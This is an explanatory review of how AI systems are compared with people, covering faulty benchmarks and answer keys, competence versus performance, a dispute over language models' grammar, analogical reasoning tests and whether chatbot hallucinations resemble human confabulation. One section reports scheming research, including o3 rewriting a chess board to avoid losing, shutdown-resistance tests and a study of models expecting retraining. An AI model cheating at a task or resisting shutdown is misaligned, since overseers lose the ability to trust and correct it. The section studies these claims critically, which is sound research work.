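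Some of the answer keys were wrong too. One MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion listed "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who answered consistently was marked wrong on one of them. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants answered six questions from WiC, and according to the published counts, most disagreed with the key on three of them.

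Mistakes like these may lower people's scores more than systems' scores. Developers had trained the leading systems on thousands of examples from the same source as the test, and such systems can pick up the habits of the people who wrote the labels. In one SuperGLUE task, the label was usually "false" when the text contained a phrase such as "I don't think", even if the text did not strictly settle the question. A system can learn that pattern, but a person who reads for meaning will miss it. An earlier study by Nangia and Bowman, which Tedeschi and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the questions on which all five human judges agreed, people's scores rose relative to the systems' by more than three points on average, and on some tasks the systems' scores fell.

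Most of these flaws lowered the human score or raised the systems' scores. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the superhuman claims had no real support, but said that nobody could claim the opposite without better tests. Their criticism applies to those leaderboards and the specialised systems of the time, and is weak evidence of how today's models compare with people.

### Tests of human-like thinking that most people would not pass

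Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, found that a surprising number of tests for human-like thinking include no data from humans. The designers borrow a task from psychology, decide on the correct answers and count how many the model gets right.

Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine well-known benchmarks, on matters such as moral judgment, irony and dark humour, and gave them to 117 people. Participants rated each answer option on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, their ratings agreed with the benchmark's label 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 88%, for simple ethical questions. It was 45% for a task on recognising supportive language, where guessing would have given 50%. That task labelled the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants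 rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

A model that answered these questions exactly as most people do would lose marks, even though the benchmarks supposedly test whether a model is *human-like*, meaning that it shows the same patterns of judgment, doubt and error as people. Being *human-level* means only getting as many answers right as people do. A calculator, for example, is better than human-level at multiplication but isn't human-like. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, where people often disagree with each other and with the answer key, so the 69.7% should not be applied to mathematics or factual questions.

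*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a more uniform baseline. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match the full range of human thinking, which the paper divides into ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social understanding. Testers would give the same tasks, instructions, answer format and access to tools to the AI and to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The result for each ability would be the percentage of people the AI outperforms.

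The percentage of people that a model beats avoids the choice between an average and a vote, and it also accounts for how much people differ. If people's scores follow a bell curve centred on 70%, the earlier model that scored 78% beats 84% of people when the standard deviation is 8 points, but only 69% when it is 16 points.

Burnell and colleagues want to test AI systems with all their built-in tools, but they acknowledge that psychologists usually restrict tools when they test people, so it's not obvious what "the same tools" would mean. A representative adult is also a poor comparison for a system that will read X-rays. For such systems, Burnell and colleagues propose separate tests in the setting where the system will work.

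### The answer key is a human standard too

People write most answer keys. When an expert writes a question and its solution, the benchmark in effect gives that expert a score of 100%. A model that disagrees with the expert's solution loses the point, even if the model is right.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations chosen by specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The model, which could search the web and run code, solved 49 of them, but its score looked lower at first because several of its correct answers didn't match the specialists' answer key. When Chandra and colleagues asked the specialists to recheck these problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and their corrected answers matched the model's in every case.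 Without this check, the paper would have counted the experts' errors as the model's.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, show that this was not an isolated result. Papers that introduce physics benchmarks commonly report that models do much worse than expert physicists. Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to check six such benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists examined 250 questions on which the scorer had rejected every attempt by the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The question or the answer key was faulty in 143 cases, the scorer had rejected a correct answer in another 95, and the model was wrong in the remaining 12. One automatic scorer, for example, rejected *P*/(3√6) because the key listed the equivalent √6*P*/18.

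That check could only raise the model's score, because nobody looked for wrong answers that the answer key had wrongly marked correct. On the other two benchmarks, the physicists reviewed questions regardless of how the model had done, and still found faults in 30 of 50 on one and 21 of 56 on the other. Many of the faulty questions left out an assumption, so more than one answer was defensible.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of expert questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the first covers 202 questions and the second only the 116 that remained after the review. Dropping questions that the model failed would raise its score even if its answers were no better. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the excluded questions correctly despite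 errors in the answer key.

Errors in an answer key lower a strong answerer's score more than a weak one's. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. Someone who always answers correctly scores 90 instead of 100. Someone who is right half the time scores about 45 instead of 50, provided that their wrong answers rarely match the key's. As models improve, errors in the key therefore make up a growing share of the errors that researchers attribute to the models.

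A faulty answer key would lower the scores of both people and models that took the same test, but it puts only the model at a disadvantage when the only human in the comparison is the expert who wrote the key.

### Which side the flaws favour

Models look better by comparison when the people tested are badly paid, rushed or without their usual tools, because those people score below what they could achieve. Errors in the answer key usually make models look worse, unless a model has learned to reproduce them. A missing human baseline also tends to make a model look worse. A score of 70% on the nine benchmarks that Ying and colleagues tested would look mediocre by itself, but people agree with the labels only about 70% of the time.

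In reporting its safety testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so its chart did not show how the model compared with human experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

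Their own comparison has a flaw in the other direction. On a virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini only had to choose one. The format can change scores substantially. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier format and 44% on the harder one, and its predecessor o1 scored 59% and 35%.

In safety tests, a high score is a warning, because it suggests that the model could help someone make a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that a weak human baseline therefore makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Having no baseline can also hide a real danger. When testing people is impossible, STREAM suggests asking experts in advance what score would worry them. It also allows some developers to compare their model with a more capable one, but warns that repeated comparisons of this kind can make each new model look unremarkable while capability keeps rising.

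## When does an error show a lack of ability rather than a slip?

Even a fair count of errors doesn't show which ones come from a lack of ability and which are slips. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of native English speakers, who sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday". Nobody concludes that they don't know the past tense of "swim". The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance for such cases, where speakers know the rule but limited memory or attention keeps them from applying it. Other errors do show a lack of competence, as when someone who speaks only English can't understand a Mandarin sentence, however alert they are.

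Whether machines "know" anything is disputed, so Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers make allowances for people's failures that they rarely make for models'. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023), a study of grammar, explicitly treats the two differently. It attributes people's mistakes to tiredness, distraction, pressing the wrong key and variation in how people speak, and states that "such performance factors are absent from LMs". Language models don't get tired, but other factors can prevent them from giving answers they are capable of giving.

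### An inflated picture of human ability

The philosopher Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, blames part of the asymmetry on *anthropofabulation*, which means defining a mental ability by the human version of it and then exaggerating how well humans perform. He developed the idea from animal research, in which some psychologists compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind plexiglass, and overlooked how much the setting might have helped the children.

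One of Buckner's AI examples is the complaint that neural networks need far more practice than people. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000. Buckner replies that critics undercount human experience. They might count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, but human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, or at least 6,000 in ten minutes, and the brain replays memories during sleep. He suggests that the infant's total is in the tens of thousands.

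Buckner admits that it is hard to decide what to count. For Lee's total to match AlphaGo's, each of his games would have to count as 2,000. The argument makes that conceivable but doesn't establish it. The recount is a good reason to check the human side of a comparison before calling a machine deficient, but it doesn't show that people and machines learn equally efficiently, and Buckner says he isn't trying to prove a deep similarity between them.

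### Fair tests for different kinds of mind

Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. Psychologists suspected that clumsy hands were the cause, so they used a test that didn't involve hands. Babies stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone wants researchers to take the same care with machines, and draws three methods from studies of image-recognition programs.

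Researchers can give a program a human limitation before comparing its errors with people's. A program can mistake a cat for a dog after a change to the photograph that is too slight for people to notice. People and the program may differ here only because the human eye doesn't pass the change on to the brain. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several programs and searched for changes that still fooled them. Those changes also made the cat look more like a dog to people, and people who saw the picture for only a moment called it a dog.

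Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitation. Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", partly because they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such labels, the people's answers matched the program's more often than chance.

A fair comparison sometimes requires testing people and programs on different materials. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph but suddenly fail once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Programs declined gradually on the same patches. But the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the programs, the programs also failed suddenly.

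A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge how shapes relate to each other. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other, but scored at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. Poor vision or a restricted list of labels could not explain this, since people did well and chose between the same two answers as the networks. Firestone compares the result with that of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose trainers taught him sign language because chimpanzees cannot produce English sounds. Nim learned some signs but no grammar. The nine networks predate today's chatbots, so their failure illustrates the method but is not evidence about current systems.

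*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a model's score on an intelligence test or personality questionnaire may not mean what a person's score means, because psychologists validated these tests on people. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a model intelligent or extroverted. But a test designed only for AI cannot show whether people make the same error.

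### Obstacles and unfamiliar methods

Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases that can distort judgments of models. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of ability, when something unrelated to that ability may have caused it.

The error may come from an extra demand in the task, as in Lampinen's study of nested sentences, described earlier, where at first only the people had been trained. Given a few examples, the models handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples might conceivably have taught the models a trick specific to the test, but the people's training could have done the same.

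Too little computation can also keep a system from showing an ability it has. In one test item, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. The question is what was too big. An experimental model that processes a question in repeated internal steps answered "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. It had learned nothing in between, much like a student who cannot do a sum in their head but can do it on paper. The obstacle can also be inside the model, as in some networks that have learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic but still give wrong answers because memorised answers interfere with it.

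The other bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a success because the model achieved it differently from a human. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general but non-human way to add. Only the second can add numbers it has never seen, which is why it counts as competent. One objection is that humans are the proper yardstick because they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept humans as a starting point, but if an ability is defined partly by how human brains produce it, no experiment could show that a machine has it.

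### The grammar dispute

Between November 2022 and February 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked three OpenAI models, ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3), whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical, and the researchers asked about each one ten times. The models answered yes 75% of the time and were right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models often changed their answers when asked about the same sentence again.

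Eighty native speakers took the test too, each judging ten sentences ten times. They were much better than the models at spotting ungrammatical sentences, and they became more accurate and more consistent with repetition. Chance variation doesn't explain the models' errors, because the share of yes answers rose to 85% when Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence. But a model might keep answering yes either because it has no grasp of grammar or because it is bad at answering questions about grammar.

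To separate these explanations, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, compared the probabilities that models assigned to paired sentences, rather than asking the models for a verdict. The sentences in each pair differed only in the relevant point of grammar, as in "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". On most kinds of sentence, the models gave the grammatical version the higher probability all or nearly all the time. They did worse on sentences with clauses nested in the middle, but people had scored only 47% on those.

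Hu and colleagues reanalysed Dentella's human judgments and found that some of the apparent errors may not have been errors. For instance, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key marked as ungrammatical. Others accepted "themselves" for a single person. Speakers who use English that way have neither slipped nor failed to learn a rule.

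Hu and colleagues also repeated the original question with the exact instructions people had received, including which letter to answer with. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. Both davinci models still scored near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied in 2024 that this was a double standard in the models' favour, because people had judged sentences one at a time while the models only had to give the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. They scored single sentences by *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, which is higher for less probable sentences. Even the best cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences classified only 60% correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about as accurate as the models' original answers. They also objected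 that Hu and colleagues had excluded some replies that ignored the instructions and marked others as correct, and suggested that the newer models might have been trained on online copies of the sentences.

A cut-off on total surprisal is a poor test of grammatical knowledge. Suppose each word of an ungrammatical four-word sentence has a surprisal of 8, and each word of a correct twenty-word sentence has a surprisal of 5. The totals are 32 and 100, so the correct sentence looks worse merely because it is longer. This would happen even with a model that had learned every rule, which is why Hu and colleagues compared closely matched pairs. Leivada and her co-authors answer that needing a pair is itself a difference from people. That is a fair objection to calling the models' judgments human-like, but it doesn't show that the models lack the rules. In *Language Models as Models of Language*,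 Millière (2024) reviews growing evidence that models learn the layered structure of sentences, even when trained on about as much language as a child might encounter.

Dentella and colleagues had already raised a more general worry that if "any test that works for humans may be challenged as unsuitable" for models, no failure could ever count against a model. Testing the proposed excuse avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues blamed the demand for an explicit verdict, and when they removed it, the models did much better. If the models had still failed, that demand would not have explained their errors. The two davinci models seem to have learned a good deal of grammar while being nearly useless at answering questions about it, which is the ability someone using them as proofreaders would have cared about.

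### When the human comparison supports the criticism

Testing people can also strengthen the case against a model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) examined earlier claims that GPT models reason by analogy as well as people do. They changed the problems in ways that should not matter to anyone who understood them, and gave the original and changed versions to both people and models.

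In one task, participants read a story and chose which of two others was more analogous to it. Lewis and Mitchell varied the order of the choices and, separately, reworded the right answer so that it no longer resembled the first story sentence by sentence.

| Share correct | Right answer first | Right answer second | Original wording, both orders | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 72% | 86% | 72% |
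| People | 78% | 78% | 78% | 70% |

In Lewis and Mitchell's study, the order of the answers affected GPT-4 but not people, so difficult stories alone cannot explain the gap. Rewording the stories hurt both, and people also seem to have relied on superficial resemblance, so some of GPT-4's 14-point drop after rewording may reflect a weakness that people share. With only 18 stories, Lewis and Mitchell could not establish that rewording hurt GPT-4 more. Despite its order bias, GPT-4 was more accurate than people overall on the original stories.

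Their number puzzles provide stronger evidence of a limitation. Each puzzle was a grid with a missing entry, which was always in the bottom-right corner in the original version. Moving the gap cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly said where the gap was in all nine checks, so it had not misread the layout.

A third task, completing letter patterns in a scrambled alphabet, led to a dispute about why the models made errors. Webb and colleagues, who had made the original claims, argued that the task required counting, which the models did badly. When GPT-4 could run computer code, it matched or beat people on several types of problem, but was less successful at sorting letters or repairing a sequence. Lewis and Mitchell replied that solvers only needed to know which letter came next, and that GPT-4 could identify it every time when asked directly.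 Millière and Rathkopf give more weight to the counting explanation, because people could look back at the alphabet to keep track.

These results come from models released by 2023 that were not asked to reason step by step. Two later versions of GPT-4 did no better on the stories or number puzzles, but Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained to reason before answering. A model that fails a question can sometimes answer it correctly with more reasoning, so their figures are a poor guide to how well current models perform.

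Researchers soon disagreed about these *reasoning models* too. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested them on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually, for example by adding disks or blocks. Ordinary models did as well or better on easy versions, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both scored zero on the hardest, and Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental limits.

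*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, objected that some puzzles had no solution and that others required more output than the models could produce. Moving a stack of *n* disks between pegs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 1,023 moves for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen, although the same short rule solves both. A model that stops writing partway through may still have learned the rule.

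Later results make the broader claim about limits look weak. GPT-6 Astra solved the physics problems described in the previous section, which required long reasoning on unfamiliar material. But it could run code, so its success doesn't show what a model can do when it has to write out every move.

### Mistakes that look like misconduct

A tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in may be cheating or may have misjudged it. One such call cannot show which, but a series might. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) uses this example to criticise research on *scheming*, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. The paper compares this research to early research on apes and language, including work with a chimpanzee named Nim. Nim's trainers were excited by his signing until one of them, Herb Terrace, studied the videos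 and found that they had been prompting him without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study which reported that models hacked a chess game to avoid losing. The study counted unexpected moves as possible hacks because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, but an unexpected move may just be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, was hacking.

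Summerfield and colleagues therefore call for control conditions, which are comparison tests that help rule out more ordinary explanations. Some researchers had told models to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut themselves down, and treated wavering between the two as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest an equivalent test in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much, conflicting instructions may explain both results. They praise an Anthropic study that varied only whether the supposed user was on a free or paid plan, which determined whether the model had reason to expect retraining.

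Summerfield and colleagues anticipate three objections. Researchers who worry about the worst case may need only one example to show that a behaviour is possible. New models appear every few months, so a warning that waits for every control could come too late. And a model capable of scheming is a risk even if it has no tendency to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues agree that early publication is sometimes justified and that capability alone creates some risk. But they argue that one example cannot show how likely a behaviour is, and that a model that misbehaves only on instruction is less worrying because people can instruct it differently.

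The critics' case is strong for claims about what a model *can* do, but much weaker for claims about what it *tends* to do or why. If an agent damages a real system, we can know that harm occurred without a control condition, though finding the cause may still require one. Summerfield and colleagues assessed evidence available by mid-2025, most of it from staged scenarios, so we can't infer from their criticism how today's models behave in real use.

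### Telling a slip from an incapacity

In the library example from the first section, a chatbot gave the year 1867 instead of 1876. The library could start by asking again in new conversations, without hinting that the first answer was wrong. If the chatbot then gives 1876 nine times out of ten, the original answer was probably a slip. Retries are weaker evidence for yes-or-no questions, because someone tossing a coin will get at least one right answer in three attempts 87.5% of the time. The chatbot has to be right more often than it would be by guessing.

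The library could also test whether an aid helps the chatbot, such as more time to reason or a worked example of a different question. A useful aid removes an obstacle without supplying the missing ability. If the library gave the chatbot an encyclopedia entry containing the date, a correct answer wouldn't show that the chatbot had known it. To check an aid, the library could give it to someone known to lack the ability. If that person improves just as much as the chatbot, the aid is supplying the ability.

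Finally, the library could check which other questions the chatbot gets wrong. One reversed pair of digits among hundreds of correct dates suggests a slip, while errors on nearly every question about the 1870s suggest a gap in knowledge. The image networks that could tell whether shapes touched, but not whether they matched, had this kind of gap. But an obstacle can also produce a regular pattern of errors, as the davinci models' tendency to answer yes did, so the pattern is most informative when considered together with retries and aids.

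A person or model can also have an ability that fails under predictable conditions. GPT-4 chose the right story every time when it came first, but missed it more than a quarter of the time when it came second. Slips and ignorance equally mislead readers who get only one answer. Asking twice or swapping the order of the choices can expose an unreliable ability, but filling a gap in knowledge requires another source.

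## Is a chatbot's false statement the same error as a person's false memory?

People sometimes fill a gap in their knowledge without noticing. *Confabulation* means filling such a gap with a false statement or explanation, sincerely or fluently and without intent to deceive. AI researchers usually call a language model's fluent but false or unsupported statement a *hallucination*. Some people think hallucinations are confabulation too. If they are right, anyone who judges a chatbot more strictly than a person needs a reason other than the nature of the error.

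### False memories in patients and in healthy people

The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch described a man with brain damage who had been married for more than thirty years. When an interviewer asked how long, he said about four months. He also said, correctly, that he had four grown-up children. The interviewer asked how he had managed that in four months, and he replied that they were adopted. He apparently invented the adoption on the spot to reconcile his other two answers.

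Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, quote Bortolotti and Cox's definition of confabulation, in which a person tells an inaccurate or badly supported story but believes it and may stick to it when challenged. Researchers disagree about how broadly to apply the term. Many now apply it to healthy people too, including young children and adults under hypnosis, and to false explanations of one's own choices.

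Healthy people also misremember, because they rebuild an event from fragments, general knowledge and assumptions about what must have happened. The psychologist Ulric Neisser checked one such reconstruction against a recording. In June 1973, John Dean, President Nixon's former White House counsel, told a Senate committee about meetings on the cover-up of the Watergate burglary. His opening statement ran to 245 pages and was so detailed that reporters called him a human tape recorder. The public then learned that Nixon had been taping his conversations. For *John Dean's Memory* (1981), Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings.

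Dean had testified that Nixon opened the meeting of 15 September 1972 by saying that Haldeman, the chief of staff, had kept him posted on Dean's work. According to Dean, Nixon then praised that work and said he was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy, one of the men a grand jury had just indicted. Dean remembered answering that he couldn't take the credit and that the matter might unravel one day. Almost none of this is in the transcript of the opening exchange. Later in the meeting, Dean told Nixon the opposite, that nothing was going to come crashing down.

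John Dean remembered the meeting on 21 March 1973 better, probably because he had prepared what he was going to say. But he wrongly remembered its conversation about raising a million dollars for the burglars as part of a meeting eight days earlier.

Dean's quotations were mostly wrong, but Neisser concluded that Dean was right about what mattered most, which was that Nixon knew about the cover-up and went along with it. Dean had merged what he learned over many conversations into a few scenes and had given himself a somewhat larger part in them.

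### How a language model comes to state a falsehood

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors to two stages of a model's development.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling follows learnable patterns, but nothing in a person's name indicates their birthday. If the text never mentions the date, the best the model can do is spread its probability over all 365 days. When it picks one, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

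Researchers can estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training text by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. Birdwatchers can use the same reasoning. If 20 of their last 100 sightings were of species they saw only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next bird will be a species new to them. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the text mentions them many times.

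This estimate is a special case of a more general result, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a test consists half of valid statements and half of randomly chosen false ones. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − *V*/*E* − δ

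Here *V* is the number of valid statements, so *V*/*E* is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text, and it should be small after pretraining. If both terms are negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements will write falsehoods at least 20% of the time.

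The result applies to models straight after pretraining. Developers then train them further, partly to reduce these errors, and a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

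Exams can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and the chance of being right is *p*, a guess gains *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

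The follow-up also tested a simple remedy on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated how wrong answers would be scored, a version of the remedy improved the score at every penalty tested. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

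The experiment shows that ordinary scoring can make a useful remedy look harmful, but not how many of today's false answers result from developers pursuing high scores. Kalai and colleagues identify a plausible difference between chatbots and people, who also bluff in exams but learn outside school that admitting ignorance often helps.

### Confabulations, guesses or neither

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that models' confabulations are "exactly what people do". He said this in a talk that Marcus transcribes and disputes in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. Hinton has used Dean's testimony to make the same point in other lectures.

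Marcus replies that people rarely make things up wholesale unless they have a disorder such as schizophrenia. ChatGPT stated that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta, and he says he has never met anyone who would invent such a thing except as a joke. He suspects that the model confused him with Gary Oswalt, the illustrator of a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He argues that similar errors can have very different causes, and that the cause of the Henrietta error is not what makes him forget where he left his car keys.

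Dean is an imperfect example for Hinton because he had been in the room with Nixon and, despite his errors, was right about the cover-up, whereas the model's false claim that Marcus had a chicken preserved no larger truth. But Marcus explains that the model combined pieces of real information, which is similar to Neisser's account of how Dean merged several conversations. The two processes may therefore have more in common than Marcus allows.

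Even a real difference in cause would justify a stricter standard only if it changed which other answers are likely to be wrong or how to prevent the next error.

Pantsar and Fabry reject all the popular names for these errors. They treat the names as metaphors, which should explain something unfamiliar by comparing it with something better understood. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because their parts don't correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is unclear. Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Hallucination involves conscious perception, and there is no evidence that chatbots have it. A chatbot's error occurs in producing language rather than in perceiving anything. Researchers also define hallucination inconsistently.

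They make a similar case against "confabulation". Its definitions vary too, and narrowing it to false memories of one's own past doesn't help, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. People also confabulate to make sense of their lives, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do this. (The abstract of the Pantsar and Fabry article that appeared in the journal *Synthese* in 2026 criticises only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting".)

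"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* prefers this term because chatbots generate text without any step that checks whether it is true. Pantsar and Fabry also reject this term.

Their objections to "hallucination" are convincing, but their case against "confabulation" is weaker. Someone who invents a tax rule when asked about pensions is filling a gap in general knowledge, not misremembering their own past, and filling such gaps is much closer to what chatbots do. A metaphor can also be useful without matching exactly. The problem with "confabulation" is that it usually implies sincere belief, and it is unclear whether a model believes what it states.

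Scott Alexander's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) compares a chatbot's false statements to a student's guesses in an exam. Alexander guessed on multiple-choice questions at school, but he never answered "Who invented the cotton gin?" with "Thomas Edison", although he reckons Edison is the right answer to 10% of such questions in American history. He never made up whole essays either. He still remembers how embarrassing it was when a classmate bluffed his way through a presentation. He argues that models lack this shame, so they guess whenever guessing might earn a reward.

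Alexander nearly called the errors lies, because researchers have found that features associated with deception are active inside a model while it hallucinates. Friends talked him out of it, since the model has no better answer to conceal. If Alexander is right, a model may still give an answer despite some internal sign that it is doubtful. That would be an important difference from Moscovitch's patient, who apparently believed what he said.

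His analogy fits benchmark scoring better than pretraining, where he says that wrong guesses go unpunished. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word rather than giving a single answer. The penalty grows as the probability assigned to the correct word falls, so putting probability on wrong words increases it.

The comparison with students makes the error seem more human but not necessarily more excusable. Examiners know that candidates guess, whereas people who ask a librarian when something happened expect to be told if the answer is a guess. A librarian who regularly made up dates without saying so would be reprimanded.

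In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Xu (2025) argues for more tolerance of models' errors because any learner, human or machine, has to apply limited experience to new situations and will sometimes get them wrong. He compares these errors with the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory, such as that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. He argues that treating hallucinations as categorically unacceptable risks holding machines to an overly human-centred standard.

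That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a hospital or a library can't use it to decide how many errors to accept. Xu also argues that answering "I don't know" is not a general solution, because a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2. Kalai and colleagues propose penalties that allow for this by discouraging only answers that are likely enough to be wrong.

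### Made-up answers from a person and from a model

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) compared invented answers from a person and an AI model. A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, writing down whatever came to mind. The questions covered subjects such as medicine, finance, law and programming. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the person wrote that it corrects the folding of proteins, when it in fact cuts DNA. Marín then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions.

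Four programs that measure text similarity were tested on detecting the false answers. A program succeeded if it rated the correct answer as more similar to the question than the false one, which would happen half the time by chance. Depending on the program, this detected 69% to 78% of the person's inventions and 73% to 76% of the model's. The same programs detected 88% to 97% of the false answers in HaluEval, a standard collection written by an AI. High scores on such collections may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will do on the errors that people and chatbots make in practice.

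The similar detection rates don't show that the person and the model made the same kind of error. All the human answers came from one individual, who had to respond even without knowing the answer, and the model was following an instruction to write falsehoods. Marín also measured how well software, rather than readers, detects false answers. But the CRISPR answer qualifies Marcus's claim, since it shows that a healthy person can invent an entire mechanism when "I don't know" isn't an option.

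Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated missing knowledge from failed recall. They compare failed recall to the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. To look for failed recall in models, they took factual questions that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had got wrong, and varied the wording, the instructions and the settings that control how a model picks its words.

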